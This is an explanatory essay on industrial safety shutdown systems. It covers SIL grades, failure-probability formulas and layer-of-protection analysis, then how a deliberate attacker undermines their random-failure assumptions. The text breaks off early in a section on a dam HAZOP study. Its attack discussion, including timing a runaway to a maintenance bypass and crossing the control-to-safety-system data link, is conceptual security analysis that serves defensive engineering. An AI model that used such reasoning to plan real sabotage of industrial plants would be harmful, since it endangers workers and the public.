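# Random-failure assumptions in safety shutdown systems and the intelligent attacker

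## How an industrial safety shutdown works and what a safety integrity level promises

A safety instrumented system (SIS) automatically shuts down an industrial process when it becomes dangerous. Oil refineries, chemical works, paper mills and gas plants all use them. Sensors measure the process, a logic controller compares the measurements with a limit, and valves or switches act when a measurement passes that limit. Because the system rarely has to act, engineers can't judge its reliability by watching it work. Instead, they estimate the probability that it will fail to act when needed, and sort these probabilities into four grades called safety integrity levels (SILs). The calculations behind the grades treat failures as random, such as a part wearing out at an unpredictable time. An attacker can disable the same part deliberately and choose when to do it, and it is far from clear how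 much of the calculation holds in that case.

### A reactor and its high-pressure trip

In one example of a chemical reactor, two liquids react and give off heat, which cooling water carries away. If the cooling fails, or too much liquid flows in, the mixture heats up, the reaction speeds up, and the pressure climbs until the vessel bursts. The reactor in this example normally runs at 6 bar and is designed for 12.

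Four safeguards, which engineers call protection layers, protect the vessel from bursting. The control system, which IEC 61511 calls the basic process control system, adjusts the feed and the cooling to hold the pressure near 6 bar. At 8 bar an alarm sounds, and an operator has some minutes to step in. At 10 bar the SIS, which has its own pressure sensor and logic controller, closes a shut-off valve in the inlet pipe to cut off the feed to the reaction. At 12 bar the pressure pushes back a spring and opens a relief valve, which is purely mechanical and has no wiring or software.

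A safety function is an automatic action that brings equipment to a safe state. In this system, it closes the inlet at high pressure, and the safe state is a reactor with no fresh feed. A demand is a dangerous condition to which the function must respond, such as a pressure rise that the control system and operator have failed to stop. The shutdown that follows is a trip, and a trip that occurs without a dangerous condition is a spurious trip.

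A usable safety function specifies what triggers an action and how quickly it must happen, as well as the action itself. IEC (2022), in an overview of the general standard for such systems, gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds once a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The limit must be above the normal operating range and far enough below the hazardous pressure to allow for sensor error and the time the valve takes to move.

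The trip has its own sensor, separate from the control system's, because a single fault in a shared sensor could create a danger and also disable the protection against it. Suppose a shared pressure sensor stuck at 5 bar. The control system would try to raise the pressure by letting in more feed, and the trip, reading the same 5 bar, would stay idle. The guidance to the process-industry standard, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), describes this problem for a shared level sensor. It recommends separate sensors and valves in most cases, and warns that sharing is hard to justify even at the lowest SIL.

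The shut-off valve is also designed to fail closed. In the usual design, electric current keeps the valve open against a spring, often by way of compressed air. To trip, the logic controller cuts the current and the spring closes the valve. Engineers call this de-energise-to-trip. A blown fuse, a severed cable or a dead power supply therefore stops the plant just as a genuine trip would, which is safe but expensive. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper on protecting particle accelerators, presents this design as the standard answer to loss of power or of a control signal. Some systems instead need power to trip, so their designers must add backup supplies and circuits that detect a broken wire.

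De-energise-to-trip protects only against failures that resemble a loss of power. A valve that has rusted open stays open when the current stops, and a sensor stuck at 6 bar keeps sending a signal that looks normal. These are dangerous failures because they leave the safety function unable to act, and they can go unnoticed until somebody tests the equipment or a demand occurs.

After a trip, the system holds the safe state until someone resets it, because an automatic restart could bring the danger straight back. Operators normally also have a stop button that works the valve without going through the logic controller.

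### The two standards

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes both standards. IEC 61508, the general standard, covers safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment in any industry, from railway signals to crane load indicators. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. Broadly, the manufacturer of a safety controller follows IEC 61508, while the company that designs, installs or runs the shutdown system follows IEC 61511. Machinery and nuclear power have their own sector standards.

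IEC 61511 first appeared in 2003, and the current edition of its main part dates from 2016, with an amendment from 2017 (IEC, 2026). The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the first part of its third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### From hazard to required risk reduction

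The whole method depends on the definitions of harm, hazard and risk. The 2003 text of IEC 61511, available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, whether direct or through damage to property or the environment. IEC 61508 also counts damage to property or the environment as harm in itself. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is.

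That last definition does not include the cause of the harm. A vessel burst every thousand years is the same risk whether the cause is corrosion, carelessness or malice, but whether anyone can estimate that frequency depends on the cause.

The steps from hazard to safety function come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which governs all international safety standards. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a critical reading of the two standards, describes the steps. Engineers first identify the hazards. For each one, they estimate the worst harm that could result and how likely it is. Using the worst case is a deliberately cautious shortcut, since the full spread of outcomes is usually unknowable. They then compare the result with the risk that the company or the regulator will tolerate, and reduce the risk if it is too high.

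Risk reduction starts with the process itself, since a smaller vessel or a milder reaction needs less protection. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the current text of IEC 61511, puts inherently safe design ahead of any protective system. The protection layers address only the risk that remains, and each layer provides part of the remaining reduction.

In this illustrative example, the reactor's control system lets the pressure run away once in five years, and the company will tolerate a burst vessel once in 100,000 years. The protection layers together must therefore make the accident 20,000 times rarer, though they do not make it less deadly. The analyst credits the operator, prompted by the alarm, with stopping nine runaways in ten, a factor of 10. The relief valve is too small for the fastest reactions, so the analyst credits it with another factor of 10. That leaves a factor of 200 for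 the trip, which may fail no more than once in 200 demands.

The standards limit how much risk reduction an analyst can claim. A company may claim a factor of at most about 10 for an operator's response to an alarm, or for an ordinary control system acting as a safeguard, unless it builds that layer to the requirements of IEC 61511. It also may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. These limits prevent analysts from placing too much confidence in equipment that was not designed for safety. They also show how much a risk assessment depends on convention and judgement, even when every line contains a number.

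### Random and systematic failure

A factor of 200 is a target, and whether a real trip meets it depends on how the trip can fail. The standards recognise two kinds of failure.

Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, such as a hardened seal, a cracked solder joint or a worn relay contact. Nobody can predict when a particular pressure sensor will fail, but across thousands of similar sensors, failures occur at a fairly steady rate. Engineers can take such rates from field records and use them to calculate the probability that the whole safety function will fail.

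Systematic failures result from mistakes, such as a wrong limit in the specification, an error in the software, or a maintenance procedure that leaves a valve bypassed. Such a failure recurs whenever its conditions recur, and replacing the failed part with an identical one does not prevent it. Carrone's example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Software carried over from Ariane 4 attempted to convert a number to a format too small to hold it, and the guidance unit shut down, although none of its parts had worn out. The backup unit gave no protection because it had the same hardware and software and stopped for the same reason within a fraction of a second. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight.

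Software does not age, so all its faults are systematic, and Carrone concludes that methods built on random failure rates cannot yield a reliability figure for it. IEC 61511 likewise holds that engineers can calculate the likelihood of random failures but can only judge that of systematic ones. The standards therefore address systematic failure with rules about how people work, which require reviews, tests, documentation, competent staff and control over changes. These rules get stricter as the consequences of failure get worse.

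Systematic failures cause many incidents. Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems and traced 44 per cent of the primary causes to the specification and another 20 per cent to changes made after the plant had started up. More than 60 per cent of the failures were already in the equipment before it entered service. IEC reproduces these figures in its overview and adds that designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures. SILs were invented, it says, because systematic failures were becoming more important, but most people remember a SIL for its probability.

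### The four levels

For a function that faces a demand about once a year or less, each SIL corresponds to a range of the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). The risk reduction factor is the reciprocal of this probability.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 down to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 down to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
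| SIL 3 | 0.001 down to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 down to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The reactor trip must reduce risk by a factor of 200, so it needs a PFD of 0.005 or lower, which puts it in SIL 2. With a demand every five years, a trip with a PFD of exactly 0.005 would fail to act about once in a thousand years. Functions that face frequent or constant demands have a separate scale, measured in dangerous failures per hour.

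A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the complete safety function, from sensor to valve. In a catalogue, "SIL 2 sensor" means only that the sensor is fit for use in a SIL 2 function. The function will still be unreliable if its valve sticks.

A shutdown system must do more than meet the target failure probability. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 also required minimum redundancy. At SIL 2, the sensors and the valves each had to tolerate one dangerous fault, which in practice meant fitting two of each, unless the devices were simple to configure and had a documented record in similar service. The 2016 edition revised these minimums. Devices must either be developed under IEC 61508 or have a proven history of use. A team with at least one senior member from outside the design project must assess the system before the first reactants introduce the hazard. Once the plant is running, its staff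 must test the trip at set intervals, control every modification, and check whether demands and failures occur as often as the designers assumed. If the reactor's pressure runs away every year instead of every five years, the trip may need a higher SIL.

SIL 4 is rare in the process industries, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text tells designers to avoid it where they reasonably can, by changing the process or adding another layer. A reliability calculation may produce a PFD below 0.00001 for a heavily duplicated system, but no one may claim a figure that low for a single function. This is because, according to the Bureau's guidance, systematic failures and failures that affect several duplicated parts at once will limit real performance long before random failures do.

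On a generous reading, "SIL 2" means that the hardware should fail by chance no more than once in a hundred demands, and that people have worked carefully enough that their mistakes should not invalidate that figure. The first claim rests on the calculation and the second on the discipline of the development process.

Both halves concern unintended failures. An intruder who has reached the reactor's network could hold back the sensor's signal, or change the logic controller's program so that the valve stays open at 10 bar. This could happen even if no part has worn out and the designers followed every development rule. The certificate would still give a failure probability of 0.005, but it is unclear what that figure means when someone is trying to make the trip fail.

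## How the failure probability is calculated and what it takes for granted

The reactor trip needs a PFD of 0.005 or lower, and its designers must show before the plant first runs that it will meet this target. They calculate the PFD from how often the parts break and how often someone tests them, both of which they can know in advance.

### One channel

A channel is the path from detecting a danger to shutting down the equipment. The simplest version of the reactor trip has one channel, with a pressure sensor, a logic controller and a shut-off valve. The controller detects some of the channel's dangerous failures within hours by running automatic checks, called diagnostics, that pick up an impossible reading or a dead circuit. The calculation depends mostly on the failures that diagnostics miss, such as a rusted valve. Technicians look for these with a proof test, in which they operate the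 equipment and repair any faults they find.

Call the rate of undetected dangerous failures L and the time between proof tests T. Suppose the channel works when a test ends. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the probability that the channel has failed by some later time t is 1 − e^(−Lt), which is very nearly Lt while Lt is small. The probability therefore starts at zero after each test, climbs in a straight line to LT just before the next one, and returns to zero once technicians have repaired whatever they find. A demand may come anywhere on that climb, so the engineer takes the average height of the line, which is half its final height:

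PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ Lt dt = LT/2

*Current Issues of Functional Safety and Cybersecurity Analysis* (Śliwiński, Kosmowski and Piesik, 2019) defines the average PFD as an integral over the test interval divided by the interval's length.

For the reactor, let L be one failure per million hours (0.000001 per hour) and T be one year (8,760 hours). Then LT is 0.00876 and the PFD is about 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 range and just inside the target of 0.005. Using the full exponential instead of the straight-line approximation changes the answer by less than one per cent. The failure rate is ordinary; a worked example in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) has valves that fail 1.5 times per million hours and are tested every year, and sensors that fail one-thirtieth as often and are tested every four years.

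The average does not show that the chance of failure rises between tests. Just after a test, the reactor's trip almost certainly works. Just before the next one, the chance that it has failed is 0.0087, and for roughly the last five months of the year it is above 0.005. The standards allow this because they set their target for the average. If the plant lets the test interval slip to two years, the PFD doubles to 0.0088 and the trip misses its target, even though the equipment has not changed.

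### More channels and a shared cause

The obvious way to reduce the failure probability is to add a second channel. Engineers call such arrangements M-out-of-N (MooN) voting, in which the plant trips when at least M of its N channels signal a trip. In a 1oo2 arrangement either channel can shut the reactor down, so the function fails only when both have failed. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both have failed at time t is (Lt)², and the average over the test interval is (LT)²/3. For the reactor this average is 0.000026, about 170 times lower than with one channel and low enough on paper for SIL 4.

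The divisor is 3, rather than the 4 that squaring LT/2 would give, because both channels are most likely to work just after a test and least likely to work just before the next. Multiplying their average failure probabilities therefore gives too low a result, even when neither channel's failure affects the other.

Few engineers would believe the 0.000026. Two sensors of the same make on the same pipe can clog with the same deposit, and a technician who sets one of them wrongly will probably set the other wrongly too. These are common-cause failures, and the usual way to allow for them is the beta factor, β. It treats a fraction β of each channel's failures as striking every channel at once and the remainder as striking one channel alone. The formulas become:

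1oo2: PFD ≈ ((1 − β)LT)²/3 + βLT/2

2oo3: PFD ≈ ((1 − β)LT)² + βLT/2

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the fuller versions from IEC 61508-6, which also include repair times and the failures that diagnostics detect. The fuller versions reduce to the two lines above when those terms are zero.

In a 2oo3 arrangement, the function fails when any two of the three channels have failed. There are three such pairs, so the divisor of 3 cancels. Plants accept the slightly higher PFD because a single faulty channel can't shut down production. The common-cause term is the same in both formulas because a cause that disables every channel at once leaves the plant no better protected than if it had only one channel.

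With β at 5 per cent, the reactor's figures are as follows.

| Arrangement | Separate failures | Common cause | Total PFD | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.00438 | none | 0.0044 | SIL 2 |
| 1oo2 | 0.000023 | 0.00022 | 0.00024 | SIL 3 |
| 2oo3 | 0.000069 | 0.00022 | 0.00029 | SIL 3 |

Common-cause failures account for nine tenths of the 1oo2 result. If one failure in twenty has a common cause, the pair's PFD is more than nine times the figure calculated for independent channels. Raising β to 10 per cent nearly doubles the PFD, to 0.00046. Adding more identical channels scarcely helps, because the common-cause term in this model does not depend on the number of channels.

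The result therefore depends heavily on β, the least certain number in the calculation. Engineers seldom measure it. Śliwiński and colleagues describe the approach in IEC 61508, in which an analyst scores the factors that influence shared failures and uses the score to look up β. They also give multipliers for different arrangements. The analyst raises β by half for 2oo3, because a shared cause that reaches two of the three channels defeats the vote, and halves it for 1oo3, where the cause must reach all three. With the 2oo3 multiplier, the reactor's figure rises from 0.00029 to 0.00039. The 61508 Association remarks that in practice people typically take the most conservative β without properly evaluating it, which errs on the safe side but provides little information about the plant.

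### A whole system, and tests that miss things

Designers usually choose a voting arrangement separately for the sensors, the logic controller and the valves, rather than duplicating a whole channel. They then calculate a PFD for each group and add the three. The 61508 Association works through an example of a high-pressure trip with 2oo3 sensors, a partly duplicated controller and 1oo2 valves, all tested yearly. The total PFD is 0.00129, which is a risk reduction factor of 777. The valves account for about four fifths of the total and the controller for almost nothing, so money for improving this system should go to the valves.

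Relaxing the assumptions in the same example lowers the factor. Raising β by half for the 2oo3 groups reduces it from 777 to 717, and allowing for imperfect proof tests as well reduces it to 295. The tests are imperfect because stroking a valve shows whether it closes, but not whether it leaks once closed. Internal leakage makes up 15 per cent of valve failures in the Association's breakdown, so a test without a leak check finds at most 85 per cent of them. The failures it misses remain until somebody overhauls or replaces the valve.

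For one channel, if the yearly test finds a fraction c of the hidden failures and an overhaul at a longer interval T₂ finds the others, the formula is:

PFD ≈ cLT/2 + (1 − c)LT₂/2

Suppose the reactor's test finds 85 per cent of failures and the overhaul comes every ten years. The failures that the test can find contribute 0.0037 to the failure probability, and those it can't find contribute 0.0066, although there are far fewer of them. The total, 0.0103, is more than twice the original figure, and the trip no longer meets SIL 2.

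LT/2 tends to dominate the failure probability when a system has an unduplicated part. Śliwiński and colleagues calculate a PFD of 0.00078 for an overpressure trip with three sensors and two valves, which is within the SIL 3 range. More than four fifths of it comes from the single logic controller and the single network that links the parts. They argue that leaving the network out, as the modelling methods in the standards do, makes results too optimistic. They give the network a failure rate of 0.08 per million hours and treat its failures as random, as they would a relay's.

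### Multiplying the layers

A PFD describes one safety function. To find out how often the reactor will actually burst, the analyst has to bring in the other safeguards, and the process industry's usual tool for this is layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. In the second edition of IEC 61511, IEC describes it in an annex of guidance. The analyst picks an initiating event, such as a failure of the control system, estimates how often it happens, and multiplies that frequency by the failure probability of every layer that stands in the way. In the notation of Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, simplified to a single initiating event:

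accident frequency = initiating frequency × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ …

The reactor's owner earlier estimated one runaway every five years. Suppose that a review now puts it at one every ten years, or 0.1 per year. If the trip were the only safeguard, it would face a demand every ten years and fail to meet one about once in 2,300 years with a single channel, or once in about 41,000 years with a 1oo2 pair. Neither is good enough for a company that tolerates one burst in 100,000 years. But the analyst also credits the operator and the relief valve with a factor of 10 each, as before:

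0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.0044 × 0.1 = 0.0000044 per year

That is one burst vessel in about 230,000 years, so the single-channel trip will do.

Designers normally work backwards, dividing the tolerable frequency by all the other factors to find the PFD that the trip must reach. The answer was 0.005 with one runaway in five years, but it rises to 0.01, the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, with one in ten. Changing one estimate, which a meeting might settle in a few minutes, can therefore change the whole specification of the safety system.

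This is why IEC 61511 does not let analysts assume a dangerous failure rate for an ordinary control system below one in 100,000 hours, or 0.088 per year. Most companies round this to 0.1 per year. According to guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards, a lower rate would fall within the range that the standard reserves for safety-grade equipment.

Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on the American committee for these standards, says the rule probably draws more complaints than any other clause, and he thinks the complainers have a point. If the figure were realistic, a small plant with a hundred control loops would have ten such failures a year, and most plants don't. He still defends the rule because control loops are loosely managed. An operator can switch one to manual without any formal review, so a failure rate calculated from hardware alone would leave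 out much of what goes wrong.

LOPA also has rules about what counts as a layer. The alarm counts for a factor of 10 only if neither the control system nor the trip uses its sensor. If a faulty flow loop is the initiating event, a pressure loop in the same control system counts as a layer only if it has its own transmitter, controller and valve. According to Jahanian, the multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent of each other and of the initiating event.

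### The five premises

Everything so far depends on five premises. Each has a definite place in the formulas.

1. Steady rate: undetected dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate, and past records of similar equipment in similar service give that rate. This is what allows a single number L, and what makes the probability of failure grow as Lt.
2. Demand independence: whether the safety function has failed has no connection with when demands come. This justifies giving every moment between tests equal weight in the average, and then multiplying that average by the frequency of demands.
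3. Channel independence: apart from the fraction β of failures that strike all channels together, each channel fails independently of the others. This produces the squared terms for 1oo2 and 2oo3.
4. Layer independence: the failure of one protection layer does not make the failure of another more likely. This allows the analyst to multiply p₁, p₂ and p₃.
5. Revealed failure: proof tests and diagnostics find the failures they are supposed to find, on schedule, and repairs put them right. This brings the probability back to zero every T hours, and it keeps the failures that diagnostics catch out of L.

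An intruder who chooses the target and the moment can undermine any of the five assumptions, but engineers had reasons to doubt all of them long before anyone worried about intruders.

### What engineers already doubt

A constant failure rate is a simplification, because equipment tends to fail more often when it is new and again when it wears out. In a committee draft of the calculation method, IEC (1997) lists constant failure rates over the life of the system as an assumption, along with similar rates for duplicated parts and enough repair teams for every known fault. Once the early failures have passed, plants can keep the rate roughly constant by replacing equipment before it wears out.

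The failure rates come from limited samples, so IEC 61511 calls for records that support the claimed rate with at least 70 per cent confidence. For the reactor's rate of one dangerous failure per million hours, that means about 137 device-years without a dangerous failure, which a large company can collect from its own sensors in a year or two. However, 70 per cent is a modest standard of proof, and according to the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, the allowance it adds is generally small compared with the other uncertainties in reliability modelling.

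Demand independence can fail simply because the control system and the trip share a pressure sensor to save money. If that sensor sticks at a low reading, as described earlier, the PFD at the resulting demand is 1. Under the guidance, the analyst adds the failure rate of any shared part directly to the accident rate, without multiplying it by the trip's PFD. If the shared sensor sticks once in a million hours, it alone produces an unanswered demand every 114 years, compared with every 2,300 years in the ordinary calculation for the single-channel trip. Bad weather can also cause a demand and disable the trip at the same time, for example if a hard frost upsets the cooling and blocks the line to the trip's sensor on the same night.

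The factor β accounts for the fact that channels don't fail independently, and designers try to keep it small by physically separating the channels and using different types of equipment. The same measures can be used between layers, but they have limits. For example, a control system and a trip that both guard against high pressure must both measure pressure. According to the guidance, buying the two sensors from different makers achieves little if the same sort of pipework connects them to the vessel.

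The guidance also warns against multiplying risk reduction factors as if the systems were independent. Adding a second, identical shutdown system to one with a factor of 3,300 would appear to give a combined factor of about ten million. The guidance calls this figure incorrect because the two systems share their technology, specification, maintenance staff and weather. Pairing the first system with a simple relay circuit of a different design gives a theoretical factor of 430,000, though the true figure will be somewhat lower. Where layers plainly depend on one another, Jahanian recommends fault tree analysis, which works back from the accident through every combination of failures that could produce it, so a shared part appears in the tree as one event with several consequences.

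Test timing causes a smaller error that is easy to miss. If a plant tests its trip and its relief valve during the same yearly shutdown, both are most likely to fail on demand in the same weeks, just as two channels are. Multiplying their average PFDs then gives an answer a quarter too low, even if the two are physically unrelated. The error is too small to justify redesigning a reactor, but it shows that independence has to apply to the test schedule as well as the hardware.

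The official method has relaxed the fifth premise. The 1997 draft assumed perfect proof testing and repair, but the 2010 text of IEC 61508-6 includes formulas for tests that miss some failures, which are the source of the factor of 295. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, has a separate entry for "test independent failures", which remain whatever the test schedule. Human error during a test can also disable a working trip. A common worry is that a technician will bypass a valve for the test and forget to remove the bypass.

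IEC 61511 requires a minimum level of redundancy regardless of the calculated failure probability, so a low result alone does not justify removing a required second valve. This guards against errors in several of these assumptions. A note to the 2003 text explains that the requirement exists partly because designs rely on many assumptions and on uncertain failure rates.

### Why the method has lasted

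With so many qualifications, it is fair to ask why anyone trusts the result. One answer is that the formula is less delicate than it looks. Each SIL spans a factor of ten, so an error of two or three often leaves a system in the same band. The Association's example fell from 777 to 295 and was still SIL 2 at the end. (The single-channel reactor trip, with its leaky valve, was not so lucky.)

IEC (2010) presents the formulas as an example technique, and the 1997 draft says they give similar results to Markov models, which track a system step by step through its working and failed states. The results differ for complex electronics, where the simpler formulas are more pessimistic. This agreement supports the algebra but doesn't test the assumptions, because both methods use the same β and the same L.

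The stronger argument for the calculation is that it is useful even when its result is inaccurate. It shows that a stuck valve matters more than a failed processor, that testing late raises the probability of failure, and that a third identical sensor is probably a waste of money. These conclusions hold even when L is far off. A plant can also compare the failures technicians find and the demands that occur with the numbers in the original analysis, and change the design if either is more frequent than assumed.

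A risk analysis is sometimes corrected only after an accident. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes the electrical fault of September 2008 at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The fault released helium much faster than the worst case that an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. Engineers then revised the scenario and strengthened the protection.

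Such corrections work because the causes of failure stay broadly the same from year to year. A seal hardens this year much as the seals in the records did, whatever the date of the next test or the state of the relief valve. Marszal of Kenexis says that most hazard analysis has always dealt with random failures of this sort, in hardware and by people. For these failures, past frequency is a reasonable guide to future frequency, and the five premises are close enough to true for the standards to correct for their inaccuracies.

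## What changes when failures are chosen: timing, layers and concealment

Rust can make a shut-off valve stick, but it does so independently of the pressure in the reactor, whereas an attacker can keep the valve open and raise the pressure at the same time. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* compares designing for such an opponent to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The paper is about the cryptographic protocols behind cash machines and pay television. It contrasts Satan's computer with Murphy's, which fails only by chance, and safety engineers have since argued about how much the two differ.

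### What an attacker can do

Engineers describe a random failure by its rate. For an attacker, a list of abilities is more useful:

- Forge: create a false signal, such as a reading of 6 bar from a vessel at 10 bar.
- Suppress: keep a true signal from arriving or taking effect, such as the alarm at 8 bar.
- Alter: change a device's program or data, such as the limit at which the logic controller closes the valve.
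- Wait: hold back until the plant is at its most vulnerable.
- Coordinate: make several devices misbehave in whatever order suits the attack.
- Learn: study the plant, try something, and use the result to choose the next step.

The first three are familiar enough to have entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Its *Inhibit Response Function* entry includes blocked commands, silenced alarms and modified firmware (the low-level software built into a device). Another entry, *Unauthorized Message* (2026), covers forged reports and lists safety controllers among possible targets. Its example is the Maroochy water breach, in which the attacker used a two-way radio to send false data and instructions to pumping stations and their central computer.

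An attacker can do damage with only one or two of these abilities. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) describes how intruders opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam in April 2025 through an internet-facing control page with a weak password. About 7.2 million litres of water escaped over four hours. Nobody was hurt, largely because the river was far below flood level, and the same command during a flood could have done much more harm.

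### Three effects on the calculation

In *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, the safety researcher Peter Bernard Ladkin names three effects of an intrusion, each of which changes a number in the LOPA multiplication. An intruder can cause a hazard, for example by letting extra reactants into a vessel whose reaction gives off heat. The intruder can also make a known hazard more frequent, or inhibit the safety function by blocking its sensor signals or changing its program so that it carries out only some of the necessary actions.

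The second effect is the easiest to overlook because it leaves the safety system untouched. In *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2016) objected to colleagues who thought protecting the safety functions from tampering was enough. Ladkin wrote that those functions may be perfect and uncompromised and still leave an unacceptable risk. Thomas (2016) agreed in a reply that a safety argument is probably invalid if an intruder can trigger the function more often than the argument assumed.

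Ladkin's example is a reactor that overheats daily when its designers expected it to overheat once a year at most. Suppose the reactor with the high-pressure trip runs away every day instead of once in ten years. The operator still stops nine runaways in ten, so the trip faces a demand about every ten days. Its PFD of 0.0044 no longer applies, because a broken trip soon meets a demand instead of sitting undiscovered until the yearly test. The trip therefore fails to stop a runaway about as often as it breaks, which is once in 114 years. The relief valve fails to cope one time in ten, so the vessel bursts about once in 1,140 years. The company tolerates one burst in 100,000 years, and this higher rate occurs even though every safeguard performs as its designers promised. The real rate would be higher still because, as Ladkin points out, repeated overheating also shortens the vessel's life.

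Staff would notice daily runaways, and IEC 61511 already requires them to compare the number of demands that occur with the number the designers assumed. But an attacker who can disable the trip needs only one runaway.

### Disabling the trip first

The PFD applies to a demand only if demands occur independently of the state of the trip. An attacker breaks this assumption by disabling the trip and then creating the demand. MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of Safety* (2020) describes attackers disabling safety functions as a prerequisite for what they do next. Its example is the Triton malware, which could reprogram a safety system while the attackers used the control system to create the hazard.

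Let q be the share of demands that an attacker creates after disabling the trip. The chance that the trip fails when a demand comes is then:

P(failure given a demand) = (1 − q) × PFD + q

With no attacks, q is zero and the reactor trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) remains 0.0044. If one demand in a hundred is a prepared attack, the PFD rises to 0.0144, which is in the SIL 1 range. Better hardware hardly helps, because a trip whose hardware has a PFD of 0.00005, in the SIL 4 range, would still fail on about one demand in a hundred. On a demand the attacker has prepared, the chance of failure is close to 1 whatever the trip's certified SIL.

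Even an attacker who can't alter the trip may gain by waiting. Suppose technicians bypass the trip for four hours during each yearly test while the reactor keeps running. Those hours add only about 0.0005 to the average PFD, because a random runaway is unlikely to fall within them. But an attacker who has seen the maintenance calendar can cause the runaway during the bypass, when the trip can't respond. Plants that stop production or post someone at the pressure gauge during a bypass remove this opportunity. Waiting for the trip's failure probability to rise between tests helps an attacker much less, since that probability is still under one per cent the day before a test.

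### A data link between two layers

An attacker can attack the trip through the safety system and create the runaway through the control system. Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, argue that a company can't reassure itself by treating these as separate intrusions and multiplying their small probabilities, because the two systems usually exchange data.

They accept that plants separate the control system and SIS hardware well enough for physical failures to be independent. The two systems are still connected by a communication link, which lets each read measurements from the other's field devices. An intruder can therefore reach the SIS directly, or take over the control system first and cross the link. The second route may be easier when the SIS is well protected, because the SIS treats the control system as trusted.

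Write b for the chance that a direct attack takes over the control system and s for the chance that one takes over the SIS. Let r be the chance of crossing the link from the control system to the SIS, and v the chance of crossing the other way. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance that the attacker holds both is:

P(both) = b(s + r) + sv − bs(r + v)

Without a link, r and v are zero and the formula reduces to bs, which is the product rule. Tantawy and colleagues tried the method on a test plant at Qatar University with real industrial controllers and a simulated reactor. With their figures for b (0.033), v (0.2813), s (0.003) and r (0.0426), the chance of losing both systems is 0.0023. Without the link it would be 0.0001, so the link makes losing both more than twenty times as likely.

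Their main equation turns this into a requirement for the safety system. Let F be the accident frequency that the company tolerates. In slightly rearranged form:

PFD ≤ [F − γ₁s − γ₂r(1 − s)] / [γ₃(1 − s) − γ₂r(1 − s)]

The three γ terms combine the frequencies of the initiating events, the failure probabilities of the other layers and the chance of a compromised control system. The numerator is the tolerable frequency minus the frequency of accidents due to attacks on the SIS. The denominator is roughly how often the accident would happen with no SIS. Classical LOPA sets every attack probability to zero, so the whole tolerable frequency is available for random failures.

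The case study concerns an overflowing reactor that could kill two or more people, with a target of one accident in a million years. The equation becomes:

PFD ≤ [1 − 148.68s − 7.6r(1 − s)] / [117(1 − s) − 7.6r(1 − s)]

| Case | s | r | Required risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical LOPA | ignored | ignored | 113 |
| Perfectly secured SIS | 0 | 0 | 117 |
| First design target | 0.003 | 0.0426 | 500 |
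| After a first design | 0.004 | 0.03 | 643 |

The requirement rises slightly even with a perfectly secured SIS, because an attacker can still disable the control system, which is a safeguard against some of the initiating events. With modest chances of a successful attack on the SIS, the requirement more than quadruples. In the last row, the engineers made the link harder to cross but left the SIS a little more exposed to direct attack, and the requirement rises again. Their hypothetical design achieves a factor of 600, so they have to improve it to 650. All four requirements are within SIL 2, so a company that looked only at the level would see no difference between them.

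If s exceeds 1 in 149, or about 0.0067, the top line of the equation is negative even when nobody can cross the link, and no safety system meets the target however reliable its parts are. Better valves can make up for a little insecurity, but beyond that point only better security can bring the system within the target. That conclusion depends less on the exact inputs than the figure of 500 does. Tantawy and colleagues chose their attack probabilities for illustration, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to assign such numbers.

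The equation probably still makes the plant look safer than it is, for two reasons. It applies the same probability of a double loss whether the demand comes from a misaligned valve or from the attacker, although an attacker would normally wait until the SIS was disabled. It also assumes that every other layer is independent of both systems. In the case study, however, one of those layers is a person who notices the problem and isolates the reactor by hand, and people often rely on the control system to tell them something is wrong.

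### The operator's alarm

Frempong-Kore and colleagues show how an attacker could defeat the automatic control and the operator together. They studied the system that opens a dam's spillway gates when the reservoir gets too high. They began with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team takes each signal or setting and asks what would happen if it were missing, too high, too low or otherwise wrong. They found 18 such deviations, all with accidental causes such as a fouled sensor or a frozen display.

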